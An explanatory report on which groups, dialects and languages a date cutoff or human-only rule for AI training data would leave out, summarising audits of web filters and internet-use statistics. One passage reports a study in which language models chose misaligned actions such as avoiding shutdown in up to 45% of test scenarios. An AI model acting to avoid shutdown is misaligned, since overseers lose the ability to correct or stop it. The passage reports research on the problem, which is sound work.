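# Groups, languages and issues missing from pre-AI and verified-human training data

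## Why value data might be limited to older or human-checked text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. People wrote most of that text, but other language models now write a growing part of it. A model's value data is the text that teaches it what people approve of, want or think right, together with the ratings that people give to its answers. If earlier AI systems have already shaped this data, a new model may learn values that come partly from those systems.

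One way to limit value data is a date cutoff, which admits only text from before a set date, usually 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another is a human-only rule, which admits newer text only if someone judges it human-written or verifies that its author is a person. Both rules leave people out. Someone who is sixteen in late 2026 was twelve when ChatGPT was released and had probably written very little online. The rules also exclude some or all text by people who got internet access recently, people who write with AI help, and people who cannot or will not prove who they are. Some or all text about moral questions that nobody had yet asked in 2022 is excluded too.

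### How values enter a model

Training starts with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text from which the model learns to predict the next word. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training text came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated scans of the web, with digitised books added. More recent publicly documented models learned from 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much, so developers rely on quality filters, which use word lists, rules or classifiers to discard pages unfit for training. The model learns opinions from the remaining text, along with grammar and facts.

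Post-training comes next and uses far less data. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers add written guidance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which a model checks its own answers against principles that people wrote and rewrites the answers to fit.

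Human ratings are few enough to check, but models also pick up values from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The underlying pretrained models showed the same split.

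In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by comparing four models whose training text differed only in its material about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this rate to 31%, while adding about 1% synthetic text in which AI systems behave well lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added text.

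Fine-tuning also shapes a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration during training. In one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly peaking within the first 9% of training steps. Preference training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly express the same values. Restricting only the preference ratings would therefore miss most of the influence the restriction was meant to limit.

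### The feedback problem

Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in those WildChat conversations and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, this is a small, direct case of one model's values passing to another.

A wider problem is that models influence what people write and think, people publish the results or rate new answers, and the next model learns from both. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes this loop and adds that models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data, so each cycle could make those biases stronger. Biases can also grow without people in the loop. In the experiments of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), repeated training on synthetic text strengthened the models' association of "nurse" with women and "professor" with men, even as the models got better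 at predicting their training text.

Language models have almost certainly changed how people write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the biomedical index, had gone through a language model, and that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences may have had substantial machine editing. Words that chatbots favour have also become more common in unscripted podcast speech. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) cautions that such findings do not yet show a whole population's language converging. A change in vocabulary is also weak evidence of a change in values.

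There is less evidence on opinions, but it is more relevant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about social issues, some of them with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. The experimenters had built the bias in, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary products. But people readily defer to AI. Glickman and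 Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked participants whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. Participants changed about 33% of their answers when an AI disagreed with them, and 0.3% when it agreed.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the feedback loop between people's beliefs and an AI's. One AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views, so those views are counted twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the loop amplifies itself and the group settles on a false belief with growing confidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Real people probably give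 less weight to each opinion as the group grows, and they can check facts, so the condition may be harder to meet than the formula alone implies.

Qiu and colleagues' real-world test used 837,989 WildChat conversations. The diversity of morally, politically or religiously loaded concepts in users' messages took a downward turn when new versions of GPT were released, as the hypothesis predicts. Over the whole year, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. They call the results early-stage evidence, which seems right. There is good evidence that models sway people and that models absorb values from their data, but it is much less certain that this feedback loop is already narrowing people's values.

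AI output can get into ratings as well as web text. Rickard (2023) noted in *The Low-Background Steel of AI* that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks such as data labelling, were already using language models to do the work.

### The two restrictions and the comparison with steel

Rickard's title refers to an older contamination problem. Steel made after the first nuclear tests is slightly radioactive, so builders of very sensitive instruments looked for steel made before them (Chemistry World, *Low-background steel*). One source was the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled in 1919 (The Register, 2025). The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the idea to data on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out (*Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset*, 2025).

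In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website, named after low-background steel, that lists archives of text, images and video from before the wave of AI-generated content. He publicised it in a June 2025 blog post, which Edwards (2025) reported on in *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we’re hoarding pre-AI content*. He also posted the link on a discussion forum as jgrahamc, where one reader pointed out that nobody can make more pre-AI content. Another wanted to use it for research, to keep AI text out of statistics on human word use. The usual worry in these discussions is model collapse, in which models that learn from model output become less reliable. The argument for limiting value data to older or human-checked text extends this reasoning to values.

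*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives the date cutoff as a simple rule, date(σ) ≤ τ, which admits a piece of text σ only if its date is no later than the cutoff τ. The rule covers both the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning examples. Its purpose in that paper was to keep out later knowledge, but the same rule would work for limiting value data to older text. It is workable at small scale. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists 26 versions of one 1.55-billion-parameter model, with training text that ends on 31 December of each year from 1999 to 2024. The rule is easier to apply to collections that are already dated, such as the historical books and periodicals in Common Corpus, which carry a year of creation. Web pages are harder to date. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, points out that even a recent crawl contains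 outdated pages and that removing duplicates can hide which version of a page survived.

A human-only rule needs a way to check who wrote the text. For web text, this could be proof of identity or a detector, which is software that estimates from the wording alone whether a model produced a text and is sometimes wrong. For commissioned data, which people produce for training and usually for pay, the developer can set terms for the writers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning data whose writers were not allowed to consult online material or output from generative AI.

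The best argument for a date cutoff is that it works without requiring anyone to detect or measure AI influence. A chatbot from 2023 cannot have influenced text from 2019, even subtly. A human-only rule gives weaker protection. People in the autocomplete experiments who rejected every suggestion still ended up with different opinions, and an essay they wrote by hand the next day would pass any human check. But a human-only rule lets in new people and new questions, which a cutoff never does.

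AI text is also not necessarily a contaminant. Edwards notes that carefully selected synthetic data can help training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the text that cut misaligned choices to 9% was machine-written, so a human-only rule would have excluded it. The web was not free of algorithms in 2021 either, because recommender systems were already selecting what people saw, though Qiu and colleagues describe the research as divided on whether these systems create echo chambers.

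According to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*, manufacturers can now make low-background metals to order. Commissioned human writing is a fair parallel. But text and steel differ in a more important way, because any clean plate will do for a detector, while text free of AI output can still come from a very skewed sample of people.

### Who counts as missing

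A group can be missing from value data in four ways. Two of them were there before anyone proposed a restriction.

| Route | Example | Origin of the absence |
|---|---|---|
| Members never wrote online | Speakers of a language with almost no digital text | Inherited from the older web |
| Members wrote only after the cutoff | People who got internet access in 2024 | Added by a date cutoff |
| Members wrote, but a quality filter discarded the text | Forum users whose dialect a classifier scores as poor English | Inherited from ordinary filtering |
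| Members wrote, but the text or its author failed a human check | A careful writer whom a detector mistakes for a chatbot | Added by a human-only rule |

Ratings also have inherited gaps. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative raters and almost entirely English data among the limits of early post-training. A restriction can make an inherited gap permanent. If a community had written nothing online by 2022, a cutoff at that date would exclude everything it writes later. A cutoff would also deliberately freeze models' norms in time. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* warns that training on human feedback already tends to leave models with norms that are frozen in time and local to the places that build them.

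Whether a group is missing also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the world's population, a group is missing when its share of the text is smaller than its share of humanity. This suits the question of whether the training data represents everyone, but it also counts gaps that the restriction didn't cause. If the baseline is today's unfiltered web, a group is missing only when the restriction shrinks its share of the text. This isolates the restriction's effect, but the web is itself unequal and now includes a good deal of AI text.

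The effect of a restriction on a group's share follows from a short formula. Let s(g) be the share of the text that comes from group g before the restriction, and k(g) the fraction of that group's text that the restriction keeps. The retained share, s′(g), is then

s′(g) = s(g)k(g) / Σ s(h)k(h),

where the sum runs over all groups h, including g. Take an invented group with 10% of the text. A rule keeps 58% of its text and 94% of everyone else's. The group keeps 0.10 × 0.58 = 0.058 of the original total and the others keep 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, so the group's new share is 0.058 / 0.904, or about 6.4%. If the rule had kept 58% of everybody's text, the corpus would have shrunk a great deal and the group would still have had its 10%. What matters for the share is the difference in k between groups.

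Under a date cutoff, k(g) is the fraction of the group's text that predates the cutoff. Under a human-only rule, it is that fraction plus the fraction that is newer and passes the check. A human-only rule therefore never keeps less of a group's text than a cutoff at the same date. But the group's share of all the kept text can still be lower if other groups' newer text passes the check more often.

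The formula also separates inherited absence from added absence. Suppose the invented group makes up 20% of the world's population. It started with 10% of the text, half its proportional share, and the rule multiplied that by about 0.64, leaving roughly a third of its proportional share. A developer could bring the group back to 10% of the text by counting each of its remaining documents about 1.6 times, but this would add no new writers or opinions. This method couldn't help a group with k(g) = 0, because none of its documents would remain.

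A fall from 10% to 6.4% may also understate the effect on the finished model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, using only questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions covered in training, the models' answers leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. This effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and the lean was smaller on questions outside the training data. Two opposed groups are a simpler case than the web, but when chatbots answer directly, a smaller group's share of the answers is probably lower than its share of the data.

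## Audits of who wrote the older English web and what filters removed

A date cutoff and a human-only rule both keep the older web, along with any gaps it had in 2022. Researchers have studied these gaps in English text by working out who wrote the pages and checking which ones the usual filters remove.

### Who wrote the pages

The developers of early language models treated a few sources as examples of good text, chiefly Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, an easily measured sign that people had found a page worth reading. Wikipedia was large, free to use and meant to cover all of human knowledge. Gururangan, Card and colleagues point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that GPT-3's developers called such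 sources high quality without explaining precisely what they meant.

The people behind these sources were not typical of the population. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016, when 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% identified as liberal, compared with 19% as conservative. These users mostly chose the pages rather than writing them. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Much of the text therefore came from professional journalists. In the United States in 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the population but 17% of newsroom staff.

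Wikipedia has a long-standing gender imbalance among its editors, which its parent organisation has tried and failed to correct. Its editors are also less likely to live in rural areas, and a small number of them write most of the content. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found 10.3 million English-language sites with a page about their creator in 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to mid-2023. About 7.7 million belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. The study used place names to assign a country to 6.5 million of the sites. Most were assigned to the United States or the United Kingdom, followed by India, Canada and Australia. Among the individuals' sites, 1.1 million named a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media,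 the most common group, while 365,000 named one in computing and mathematics.

This is probably the best available count of who owned sites on the older English web, but it leaves out people who wrote only on forums or social media, and it counts a site with three pages the same as one with thousands. It also has no figures for race or gender, because people rarely state these on such pages.

The location of a page's server is a poor guide to who wrote the page. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used corpus that Google built from the April 2019 Common Crawl. Of the 175,000 pages they located by server, 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. But many sites use data centres abroad, and India ranks third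 when sites are counted by where their owners say they are.

### How a filter decides on a page

Suppose a photographer in Manila has a 45-word web page. It contains some English captions, a greeting in Tagalog and the title of one picture, which includes the word "nude".

A blocklist filter discards any page that contains a banned word, whatever the context, so a single "nude" removes a photographer's page. C4's list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. According to Dodge and colleagues, the blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million. Long pages are at greater risk because they have more chances to contain a listed word, and the discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest.

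A rule-based filter checks surface features of a text, such as its length, and ignores its meaning. Lucy and colleagues set out the rules for Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, and the average word must be 3 to 10 characters long. More than 80% of the words must contain a letter. The page must include at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with", and must not contain too much repetition. The filter removes any page that breaks even one rule. The photographer's page is too short. Roughly 20% of sampled AboutMe pages broke the length rule, and most of those were also too short.

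A quality classifier learns from examples. To rebuild the one used for GPT-3, Gururangan and colleagues took 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as good examples, and 240 million words of random web text as bad ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase i a weight wᵢ. The weight is positive if the phrase is more typical of the good examples. For a new page, the classifier multiplies each weight by a measure of how often the phrase occurs, xᵢ, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

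P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)),

where b is a constant. The developer can discard everything below a cutoff or, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, sample pages so that those with higher scores are more likely to get in. A handful of captions has little in common with an encyclopaedia article, so the photographer's page would probably score low. A related method uses perplexity, a measure of how hard the page is to predict for a small model trained on Wikipedia, and drops the less predictable pages. Toxicity classifiers work in much the same way as quality classifiers, except that their examples are abusive and harmless text.

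Language identification estimates the probability that a page is in English, usually for the page as a whole. Developers have set different cutoffs: 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA, 0.65 for the RefinedWeb corpus and 0.99 for C4. A page can therefore pass one cutoff and fail another. Tagalog words and Filipino names could both lower the score of the photographer's page.

Some newer filters are trained on examples labeled by a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus from 2024, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value and then trained a classifier on those ratings. With such a filter, a date cutoff doesn't keep out all AI influence. A page from 2015 may contain nothing from AI, but if a language model's ratings determine whether the page gets into the corpus, that model still affects which values the next one learns.

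### Dialect

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without its blocklist to see which documents the list removed. They sorted the documents by dialect using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the model labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English. It removed 6.2% of the White-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest.

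Judging from the removal rates, African American English made up only about 0.11% of C4's documents before the blocklist. The blocklist cut that share by about a third, to 0.07%, and 97.8% of the remaining documents were White-aligned. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *Data Caricatures* and got similar results. They found 447,032 documents in what they call African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. These shares don't measure how many authors were Black, because many people who speak the dialect write mainstream English online, and their pages would count as White-aligned.

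Both counts depend on the same dialect classifier, which makes a lot of mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers trained in linguistics or computational linguistics check 1,054 of the C4 texts that it had labelled African American Language. The checkers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts for which the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. The classifier was therefore right less often when it was more confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

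Pages like that may also contain a lot of banned words, so some of the 42% could be spam. But the blocklist almost certainly removed real dialect as well. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he running", and all 17 became less frequent after filtering.

Much of the dialect text that survived is a poor record of how its speakers write. Of the filtered C4 texts in which the checkers found dialect features, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and others were forum posts or companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents labelled African American Language shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but do not represent people's everyday opinions well.

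All of this text comes from a 2019 crawl, so a cutoff at ChatGPT's release would keep it. The cutoff would also keep some machine-written text. C4's largest single source is Google's patent site, which uses machine translation for patents that exist only in other languages, and up to about a tenth of the patents in C4 may be such translations.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on web text from RedPajama-v2, a large open collection, and 13 of them gave lower average scores to African American Language than to mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia is mostly in mainstream English. The test is less convincing than the number of filters suggests, because it used only texts that the dialect classifier labelled with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 the checkers had found dialect features in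 fewer than a third of such texts. The results may therefore partly reflect how filters treat texts without dialect features, such as lists of rappers. Average scores also do not show how much text a filter would remove at a real cutoff.

A further test avoided the labelling problem by using transcripts of recorded conversations between speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts higher than tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

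### Mentions of minority groups

Several audits look for pages that mention a group, which are easier to find than pages its members wrote. The two can be very different. For example, an article attacking gay people mentions them, while a gay author's gardening blog may never mention being gay.

Dodge and colleagues looked for 22 kinds of identity term and found that the C4 blocklist was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. They read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual, so most of these pages were the kind that the list was supposed to catch. But when they grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics, and some discussed same-sex marriage. People argue about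 what is right in discussions like these, so losing them matters more for value data than losing the same amount of product listings.

Whether a filter removes a larger share of mentions of women or of men depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples from an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. A quality classifier modelled on OpenWebText removed more mentions of men, filtering out 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. The people in this audit all had entries in Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata,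 so the results show how filters treat text about well-known people and provide very little evidence about ordinary writers.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger differences. It found that the C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Central Americans the figure was 99.3%. But these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they mostly show which filter did the flagging and don't measure how often filters remove mentions of transgender people from the web as a whole. The other three filters did not flag either group at clearly higher rates. The very high figure for Central Americans also suggests that many of those sentences came from one kind of page, possibly adult advertising.

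In the same audit, two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. This is good evidence that filters remove text that a careful reader would keep, but the exact number should not be given much weight. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately. They were also unusually generous. One of them would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which most developers would delete as spam, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

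### Class, occupation and region

Gururangan and colleagues tested their copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers are useful for this test because they are all one type of writing and each school's location can be matched to census data. Overall, the students' articles scored lower than professional news. Articles from schools in cities and in richer, better-educated areas scored higher than those from other schools.

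Each of these effects was modest. When home values doubled, the average score rose by about one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects add up when a school in a wholly urban county is compared with one in a wholly rural county. If 60% of adults near the urban school and 20% near the rural school have degrees, and homes near the urban school cost four times as much, the regression predicts that the urban school will score about 11 points higher.

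Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. This is a drawback for data about values, because people often state their beliefs in the first person.

Lucy and colleagues found similar patterns by occupation. They simulated a developer who discards the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that treated all occupations equally would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. Their version of the GPT-3 classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. A classifier based on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations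 tended to score lower on all the quality classifiers, although the relationship was weak.

Individuals' pages survived filtering better than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Keeping only the 10% of pages that the GPT-3 classifier scored highest raised individuals' share from 25% to 37%. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many were product listings. The result is encouraging for value data, since a personal site is more likely than a shop to contain someone's opinions.

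Regional differences were small under the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Language identification produced larger regional differences. CLD2, a widely used tool, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some rejected pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many local names. The real loss is probably larger, because Lucy and colleagues excluded pages that scored 0.5 or less for English before testing the filters. They also tested each filter separately, while developers normally use several in a row.

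### The case for filtering

These audits don't justify training on the raw web, much of which is repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. C4's other rules had already cut the April 2019 crawl from 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million before the blocklist removed anything. Text that insults a group is also value data, and a model can learn contempt from it.

Some evidence suggests that filtering helps. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic text from the pretraining corpus made models less likely to produce unsafe text, though the models' benchmark scores also fell. In C4, the native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues found more stereotyped and inappropriate texts in the dialect sample before the blocklist was applied than after. The second finding is weak because the speakers hardly agreed about which texts were inappropriate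 and did not agree at all about which were stereotyped.

Groups do not always want more of their text in training data. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would rather keep their work out because of copyright or consent. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without imitating it.

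The case for using quality classifiers is much weaker than the case for using toxicity classifiers. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions of any group, while the OpenWebText quality classifier removed between 33% and 45%. The quality classifier also kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in quality scores between reliable and unreliable outlets. They also cite a study in which heavy use of the GPT-3 filter made models perform worse. A developer who wanted to protect minority writing could drop or loosen the quality classifier and still screen for abuse.

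### Which filters open corpora use

Filtering methods have changed since C4. Deas and colleagues measured how much African American Language was in 12 open corpora, the newest from 2024. The table lists the main documented filters for seven of them.

| Corpus | Main documented filters | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | Word blocklist, rules on length and punctuation, strict language identification | 0.07% |
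| The Pile (2020) | Profanity classifier, quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Gopher rules, list of blocked web addresses | 0.12% |
| RedPajama (2023) | Quality classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites | 0.007% |
| Dolma (2024) | Toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (2024) | Little filtering, with scores supplied so that users can filter it themselves | 0.18% |
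| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value | 0.0009% |

The percentages include the dialect classifier's mistakes, and the figures for The Pile and the first RedPajama cover only the parts without copyright restrictions. Even so, the differences are large. FineWeb-Edu is the part of the larger FineWeb corpus that passed the educational filter. In a sample of FineWeb, 0.03% of documents were labelled African American Language, so the filter seems to have cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth. C4's much-criticised blocklist cut the dialect's share by about a third. Some of the text the educational filter removed must have been junk, such as lists of rappers' names. But the filter would also often reject ordinary people's arguments and personal stories, whatever dialect they were written in.

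Blocklists still affect some later corpora, which include C4 and so inherit the effects of its word list. Commercial models are harder to assess. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports up to about the start of 2025 and found that developers were disclosing less about their filters than before. They found no mention of filtering harmful pretraining text in the reports for DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral or Grok-2.

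Text that a filter discarded is usually still available. Common Crawl keeps its old scans, and Dodge and colleagues have published a version of C4 made without the blocklist. A developer using a date cutoff could apply less strict filters to the original pages and recover some of the lost dialect writing and discussions of same-sex marriage without admitting anything written after 2022.

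## Counts of languages and new internet users since 2022

A date cutoff at the end of 2022 excludes everyone who came online later. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use each year. In November, it estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, were online and 2 billion were still offline (ITU, 2026).

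The blog Mr Branding (2025) lists 5.4 billion internet users for 2022, in a table that seems to be copied from ITU's 2025 series. A blog is a weak source, but the table matches the figures ITU published for 2020, 2024 and 2025. The increase since 2022 is therefore about 900 million. It could be nearer 800 million, because ITU has since raised its 2025 estimate from 6.0 to 6.1 billion and may have raised its estimates for earlier years too. The number of newcomers is higher than the net increase, because some people who were online in 2022 have since died.

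Growth was fastest before the cutoff. ITU's *Statistics* reports that 1.3 billion people came online between 2020 and 2025. According to the blog's table, about 700 million of them did so before the end of 2022.

### Where the new users are

Internet use is still lowest in Africa, at 36% of the population, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). It is 77% in Asia and the Pacific and about 90% in Europe and the Americas. In the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Ethiopia and Somalia, 34% of people were online in 2025, and the number of users was growing by 7.4% a year, compared with 3.3% worldwide.

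These rates give a rough idea of whom a cutoff excludes. If the number of internet users in the least developed countries had grown by 7.4% a year since 2022, about 19% of those countries' 2025 users would be new, compared with 10% of users worldwide. If everyone wrote the same amount, leaving out new users worldwide would cut these countries' share of the text by about a tenth.

Comparing ITU's last two yearly reports directly makes the growth look much faster. Internet use in low-income countries was 23% in the 2025 edition and 32% in the 2026 edition. But the figure for city dwellers worldwide fell from 85% to 82% between those editions, which is hard to believe when total use was rising. At least some of these changes must come from revised estimates.

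A cutoff probably barely changes the balance between men and women worldwide. In ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), the ratio of the percentage of women online to the percentage of men was 0.92 in both 2019 and 2025. In Africa it rose from 0.70 to 0.78. If the continent has equal numbers of men and women, women's share of its internet users rose from about 41% to 44%, so older African text is somewhat more likely to be by men.

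Many of the people missing from older text are still missing. Only 14% of rural people in low-income countries were online in 2025. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) reports that most of the world's offline population lives in Southern Asia and Central Africa, with more in India than in any other country.

Counts of internet users also don't show which of them write public text. The average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country uses 3.4 gigabytes of data a month, compared with 20 in a high-income country. Much of what people write on their phones goes into private messages and closed groups, which Common Crawl doesn't collect.

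### Speakers and text

Common Crawl labels each page with the languages its software detects. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used these labels to estimate that 35.9% of pages in August 2026 were only in English, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% were only in other languages. The rest had no recorded language. English therefore appeared on about 61% of pages, although fewer than one in five people speak it.

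In January 2019, 39.0% of pages were only in English and 35.8% had no English. If the late-2022 figures were between these values, a cutoff hardly changes the overall balance between English and other languages. This is surprising, given how many people have come online. One reason may be that newcomers publish few pages that a crawler can reach.

These are counts of pages, not people. A company can publish thousands of product pages in ten languages, while most people never publish one. The non-English group also includes both languages with a great deal of text, such as German and Japanese, and languages with almost none.

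The differences between individual languages are much larger. Somali has about 25 million speakers and Dutch about 24 million, according to *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026). Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) built the CC100 corpus from Common Crawl scans for the multilingual model XLM-R. The corpus had about 29 gigabytes of Dutch and 0.4 of Somali, or roughly 70 times as much text per speaker for Dutch. It had about 0.1 gigabytes of Oromo, which has 37 million speakers, mainly in Ethiopia.

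Dahir, an independent researcher who speaks Somali, combined CC100's Somali text with Somali Wikipedia and a larger web collection called HPLT v2. The three sources had 588 million tokens, and removing text that was duplicated, too short or of poor quality left 303 million. The cleaned text would make up about 0.002% of a training corpus of 14 trillion tokens, while Somali speakers are about 0.3% of the world's population.

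Some Somali text never reaches such collections because software fails to recognise it as Somali. Dahir tested three language identifiers on 200 short texts in five languages, 40 of them Somali. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and combined how much of the Somali each tool found with how often its Somali labels were right. An older tool, langdetect, scored 0.88 and a widely used version of fastText scored 0.14, a gap too large to be chance even in such a small test.

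A cutoff's effect on Somali depends on how much of the text has a reliable date. CC100's scans date from 2018, so all of its Somali text would be kept, but that is only 81 million of the corpus's 588 million tokens. A developer who could not date anything else would keep about 14% of the Somali text. If nearly all of HPLT v2's Somali text predated the cutoff, the loss would be small. Dahir does not break the corpus down by date, so the share kept could be anywhere between these two cases.

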